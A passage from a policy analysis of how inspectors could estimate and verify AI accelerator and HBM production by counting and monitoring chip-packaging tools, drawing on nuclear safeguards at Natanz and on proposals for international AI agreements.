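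Epoch AI has released its model and input parameters, so readers can change an assumption and see how the estimate changes. They can check the arithmetic this way, but not the SemiAnalysis wafer figures it relies on. No neutral body has counted Huawei's dies or stacks the way IAEA inspectors weighed the uranium at Natanz.

The amount of smuggled memory is the least certain input. Epoch estimated it from the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, which are accused of sending HBM to China. It treated revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled memory, converted it at an assumed $15 per gigabyte and assigned 80 percent to Huawei. Epoch calls the result highly speculative. Chinese buyers reportedly pay several times the normal price on the grey market. If the distributors had charged $30 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent half as much memory, and Epoch's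 total for 2026 would drop by about 115,000 chips.

Company filings offer a partial check that doesn't depend on private data. CXMT had revenue of about $8.6 billion in 2025, and its filings indicate that roughly 99 percent came from ordinary memory, according to Wang and colleagues. HBM could therefore have brought in at most about $86 million. At $15 per gigabyte, that would buy around 360,000 stacks of 16 gigabytes, enough for some 45,000 910Cs. The price is an assumption, and CXMT may have made stacks that it had not yet sold. But even if the true number were several times higher, Chinese stacks could have supplied only a small part of the 800,000 accelerators that Huawei is thought to have made that year.

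## Records and inspections that a tool count needs

If inspectors could enter the factories, they could replace most of the private data behind the Huawei estimates with records they had checked themselves. They would need a complete list of each company's packaging tools and would have to know where each tool is, how much it runs, how much good output it produces and which parts the plant uses.

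No inspection regime for packaging tools exists. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, advises them to allow exports of chip-making equipment only to countries likely to comply with "some future verification regime". Even for exports of finished chips, which the United States already restricts, nobody has set up a system for accrediting outside auditors, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

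### Proposals for monitoring chip production

Most proposals start at the fab, the factory that makes the dies, and follow the chips from there. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six would track chip production, but only three would send inspectors into fabs and two would control exports of fab equipment.

Baker comes closest to a tool count, because states would have to declare the machines that make advanced chips as well as the chips themselves. The proposal covers these ways to cheat:

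| Way to cheat | How inspectors could detect it |
|---|---|
| Declare the machines but under-report their output | Instruments on the machines or their power supply, records of materials bought, checks on what leaves the plant |
| Hide extra machines in a declared plant | Searches, comparison of the building with its declared design, purchase records, checks at the gates |
| Build a secret plant | Satellites and other intelligence, suppliers' sales records, inspections of suspected sites |

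Baker presents this as evidence that nuclear inspection methods could be adapted to chips, not as a policy recommendation. Baker also writes about fabs rather than packaging plants.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also focuses on fabs. It suggests estimating the most a fab could produce from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Floor area was a poor guide at Natanz, and the paper itself lists hidden manufacturing capacity as a way to defeat such inspections.

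Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would require key plants to register with a central body and companies to document every transfer of components. Inspectors would audit inventories and check that a fab had the capacity its owner claimed. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could be ready in less than a year, but they leave the details of production tracking to future work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using fab inspections to enforce a maximum number of chips. An output estimate would be most useful under this kind of rule.

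A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, covers packaging more clearly. It lists HBM production, testing, packaging and assembly among the steps to monitor, and would halt production at any plant where monitoring was not feasible. An international body would track transfers of chip-making equipment, and could cap annual production to keep any country from building enough spare capacity for a quick breakout. But the draft leaves the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

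Factory monitoring would still be necessary even if controls were built into the chips. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider chips designed to block prohibited work and point out that someone would first have to find the fabs.

The proposals from 2026 also mostly concern chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction with nuclear material accounting. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes working with chipmakers and taking chips apart, which would show how good the chips are but not how many there are. Koopmanschap and Barten say tracking is feasible at TSMC's advanced packaging and the three main HBM makers. They add that also tracking manufacturing equipment would strengthen controls on fabs.

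None of these proposals appears to explain how to get from a number of packaging tools to a number of accelerators. An inspectorate would have to develop that procedure itself, and the mistakes made with centrifuges suggest which records it would need:

| Record | Centrifuge error it guards against | What the company would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline inventory of tools | Assuming that Iran had 10 percent more new centrifuges than inspectors had seen | Its capacity and choice of suppliers |
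| Supplier shipments and service | Losing track of production after Iran closed its workshops to inspectors | Its purchases, upgrades and breakdowns |
| Tool locations and retirements | Guessing which idle centrifuges survived the 2025 strikes | Its factory layout and expansion plans |
| Metered operation | Counting idle cascades as working ones | Its running time and production speed |
| Verified production run | Using 2 or 3 SWU for a machine that averaged about 0.5 | Its yield |
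| Periodic count of parts | Missing uranium in cold traps or in partly enriched stocks | Its stocks, suppliers and scrap |

### The inventory and the suppliers' records

Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to register its larger clusters of AI chips and require it to update the register at least every 90 days. A tool inventory could follow the same timetable. For each tool, inspectors would need to know its serial number, model, location and number of bonding heads, as well as which step it performs and whether it is running.

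Inspectors could then compare the inventory with the suppliers' records. Suppose suppliers have sold a company 30 bonders, and the company has scrapped four and resold two. Inspectors should find 24. If they find only 20, the missing four could stack enough memory for about 88,000 accelerators a year, at the worked example's full-time rate of 21,900 per bonder.

The JCPOA allowed the same kind of check on centrifuge rotors, but Iran made the rotors itself and could end the monitoring by closing its workshops. A packaging company usually buys its tools from a supplier, often in another country, so inspectors would have a second set of records that the company does not control. Service records would also help, because monthly orders of new parts for a bonder that its owner calls idle would suggest that the bonder is in use.

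Inspectors could do this check without seeing prices. The supplier would have to give them only a list of serial numbers, delivery dates, destinations and service visits. A rival could still learn a great deal from the number of bonders in each factory, so inspectors would have to keep the list confidential.

The most obvious gap is tools that a company bought before the baseline. The company could hide some of them in a warehouse during the 120 days allowed for preparing an inventory. Suppliers' records would reveal the missing tools only if they went back far enough to cover every bonder that might still work.

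Second-hand sales are another problem, because the original supplier may never hear of them. Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would require approval for every transfer of AI chip manufacturing equipment, even between members. That rule would cover resales of bonders if bonders counted as such equipment, but the draft leaves the detailed definitions to its annex. Companies that use bonders for ordinary processors would have good reason to oppose a broad definition.

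The check would be weakest in a country with its own toolmakers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes China's equipment industry as developing rapidly, though the country remains constrained in several advanced segments. A Chinese toolmaker that sold only to Chinese factories would leave no export records, and the same government would have authority over buyer and seller. Inspectors would then need access to the toolmaker's workshops, as they did in Iran, and might count bonding heads there as the IAEA counted rotors. Baker suggests video cameras and checks at the gates for suppliers that dominate their market.

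### Following each tool

Inspectors can check locations by choosing serial numbers at random and asking to see those tools. Baker gives a formula for how many items they must examine, developed for AI chips. If M of the N tools on the list are missing, the number of checks needed to find at least one gap with probability p is:

checks = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

If 20 of 400 bonders are missing, inspectors need 45 checks for a 90 percent chance of finding a gap. If only four are missing, the formula gives 229. It allows inspectors to draw the same tool twice; without repeats, they would need 175. Sampling saves a lot of work with chips, because Baker assumes that a serious violation would take at least 10,000 of them. But four bonders are enough to matter, so inspectors might as well check all 400.

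Inspectors could monitor the plant's gates between visits. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile as they left certain former missile plants. Bonders are much larger than accelerators, so this method suits tools better than chips. It also reveals less about production than cameras over the line would. But gate checks would not find a bonder in a hidden room, and inspectors would need the building's plans to look for one.

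A tool should stay on the list until inspectors have seen it destroyed. Scher and colleagues propose this rule for chips, counting broken ones as working until someone certifies their destruction. Baker suggests that storing old chips for a set period before disposal might be enough, because they would be obsolete by then. Storage would work less well for bonders, since a factory can run an old machine slowly and still make usable stacks.

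Tools moved to other products need similar treatment. Under the draft treaty, monitoring of a plant ends once it has been converted to another use under satisfactory oversight. If the same rule applied to individual bonders, a company could declare that ten of them had been moved to ordinary processors, then return them to accelerators a year later. Inspectors should keep reassigned bonders on the list and record what they are making.

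### Meters on the tools

A power meter can show whether a bonder is on, and a counter can show how many dies it has placed. Analysts of Natanz had no such readings for individual centrifuges.

Even a perfect counter does not identify the product. The bonder in the worked example places 500 dies an hour for 60 percent of the year, or 2.63 million in total:

| Where the placements went | Number |
|---|---|
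| 10,950 accelerators at 96 placements each | 1.05 million |
| Failed products | 0.53 million |
| Other good products | 1.05 million |

If inspectors cannot confirm that the other products exist, they cannot rule out that the company used the same placements to make another 10,950 accelerators. Inspectors would therefore need shipping records for the other products too, even though the agreement does not limit those products.

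Meters could also reveal more than companies are willing to share. A detailed log of temperature, pressure and timing might expose the bonding process, while a weekly total of placements would be enough to estimate output. Baker mentions the related idea of inspecting chip-making machines to verify that they build required features into chips, and warns that this could be disruptive and raise stronger concerns about information security. Companies would more readily accept a sealed counter that records only totals. Inspectors would still have to check it against a manual count occasionally, in case someone had disconnected it or altered its readings.

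### A verified production run

To turn placements into good output, inspectors have to measure the yield. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (2026) gives the yield of a bonded system as a product:

system yield = die yield × bond yield × wafer yield

If the three yields were 95, 90 and 97 percent, only 83 percent of the systems would work, but the bonder's counter would show the same number as if they all did. Inspectors therefore need to count the stacks that pass their final test. Losses in later steps belong in the rates for those steps.

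For a 28-day run, inspectors would count the dies and unfinished stacks at the start, record which bonders were running, and count everything again at the end. Twenty bonders running throughout would log 13,440 tool-hours. If they produced 268,800 good 12-die stacks, the effective tool rate would be 240 good placements an hour. If the inspectors overlooked 20,000 of those stacks because they were still waiting for a test, they would calculate 222 an hour. This error is similar to the cold-trap problem at Natanz, and it matters less in a longer run.

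The company has a reason to work slowly while inspectors are watching. If it held the rate down to 200 during the run and then returned to 240, the inspectors would underestimate the 20 bonders' full-time capacity by 73,000 accelerators a year. They could check for this by comparing the run with the previous months' meter readings and parts consumption. Unannounced runs would make it harder for the company to prepare.

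Inspectors would also need a new run whenever the product or process changed, because the old rate might no longer hold.

Measuring a run would expose the company's yield, which may be its most valuable secret. An independent auditor could measure the run and give the inspectorate only the number of good placements per tool-hour. That would keep the other details secret, but the inspectorate would have to trust the auditor.

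### Counting parts and keeping the scrap

According to Baker, IAEA inspectors fully inventory most of some 700 nuclear facilities. A packaging inspectorate could count logic dies, HBM stacks and unfinished packages in the same way, perhaps every 90 days, and check the company's declared output against the parts balance.

The rule on certified destruction would also help with scrap, the weak point of that balance. Suppose the company had to keep every failed package until inspectors had seen it. To report 15,000 failures when it had only 5,000, it would have to supply 10,000 substitutes. If inspectors could tell a substitute from a real package, they would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one substitute by examining three packages at random.

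A rule that plants must keep failed packages would take up storage space, and the number kept would show how well the process works. The rule also wouldn't reveal parts that arrived without a record, such as HBM stacks inside imported modules, so inspectors would need to open some incoming goods.

The balance will rarely be exact, and a gap of a few percent may be a counting error. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous signs in stages. The inspectorate could ask for an explanation, then investigate a specific point, and only later demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause in operations. (They have data centres in mind, but the same order would make sense for a factory.)

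### Secret packaging plants

Good records at declared plants do not rule out undeclared ones. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under full IAEA safeguards. The serious failures involved plants the agency did not know about. It has investigated sites that turned out to be secret nuclear facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it did so mainly because of tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers after the Gulf War.

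Koopmanschap and Barten think a fab that makes advanced AI chips would currently be too large and complex to keep secret. But a packaging line with a stockpile of dies does not need a fab. Even a line with the 50 or so bonders needed to match China's stockpile of foreign HBM in a year might be as hard to find as a small enrichment plant. Inspectors would need the right to visit suspected sites at short notice, and would probably depend on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and suppliers to tell them where to go.

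### How to report an estimate

An estimate should state the tool maker's stated rate separately from the measured rate, and the number of tools installed separately from the number operating. It should specify the unit (dies placed, HBM stacks or finished accelerators) and the accelerator design. It should also distinguish expected production from the most the plant could make, and give a range for each.

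Here is such a statement for the worked example, with four idle bonders added and an invented range for the measured rate:

> On June 30 the plant had 24 single-head bonders for stacking memory, of which 20 were operating. In a 28-day verified run, the operating bonders averaged 240 good placements per tool-hour, with weekly averages from 220 to 260. The maker's rate is 500. One accelerator has eight 12-die HBM stacks and takes 96 placements. If the 20 operating bonders continue to spend half their work on accelerators, as expected, they will stack enough memory for 200,000 to 240,000 accelerators a year. The maximum is 480,000 to 570,000, if all 24 bonders work only on accelerators and the idle ones perform as well as the others. The plant's other tools can finish only 140,000 to 160,000 accelerators a year, so any further stacks would go into storage or to another plant. The memory estimates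 exclude stacks already in storage, which are enough for 12,500 accelerators.

At the manufacturer's stated rate, the 24 bonders would stack enough memory for 1.1 million accelerators a year if they never stopped or failed. The plant could finish only about 150,000 a year, so a headline with the larger number would overstate its output by a factor of about seven. Reporting only the 150,000 would leave out the spare stacking capacity, which another plant could use.
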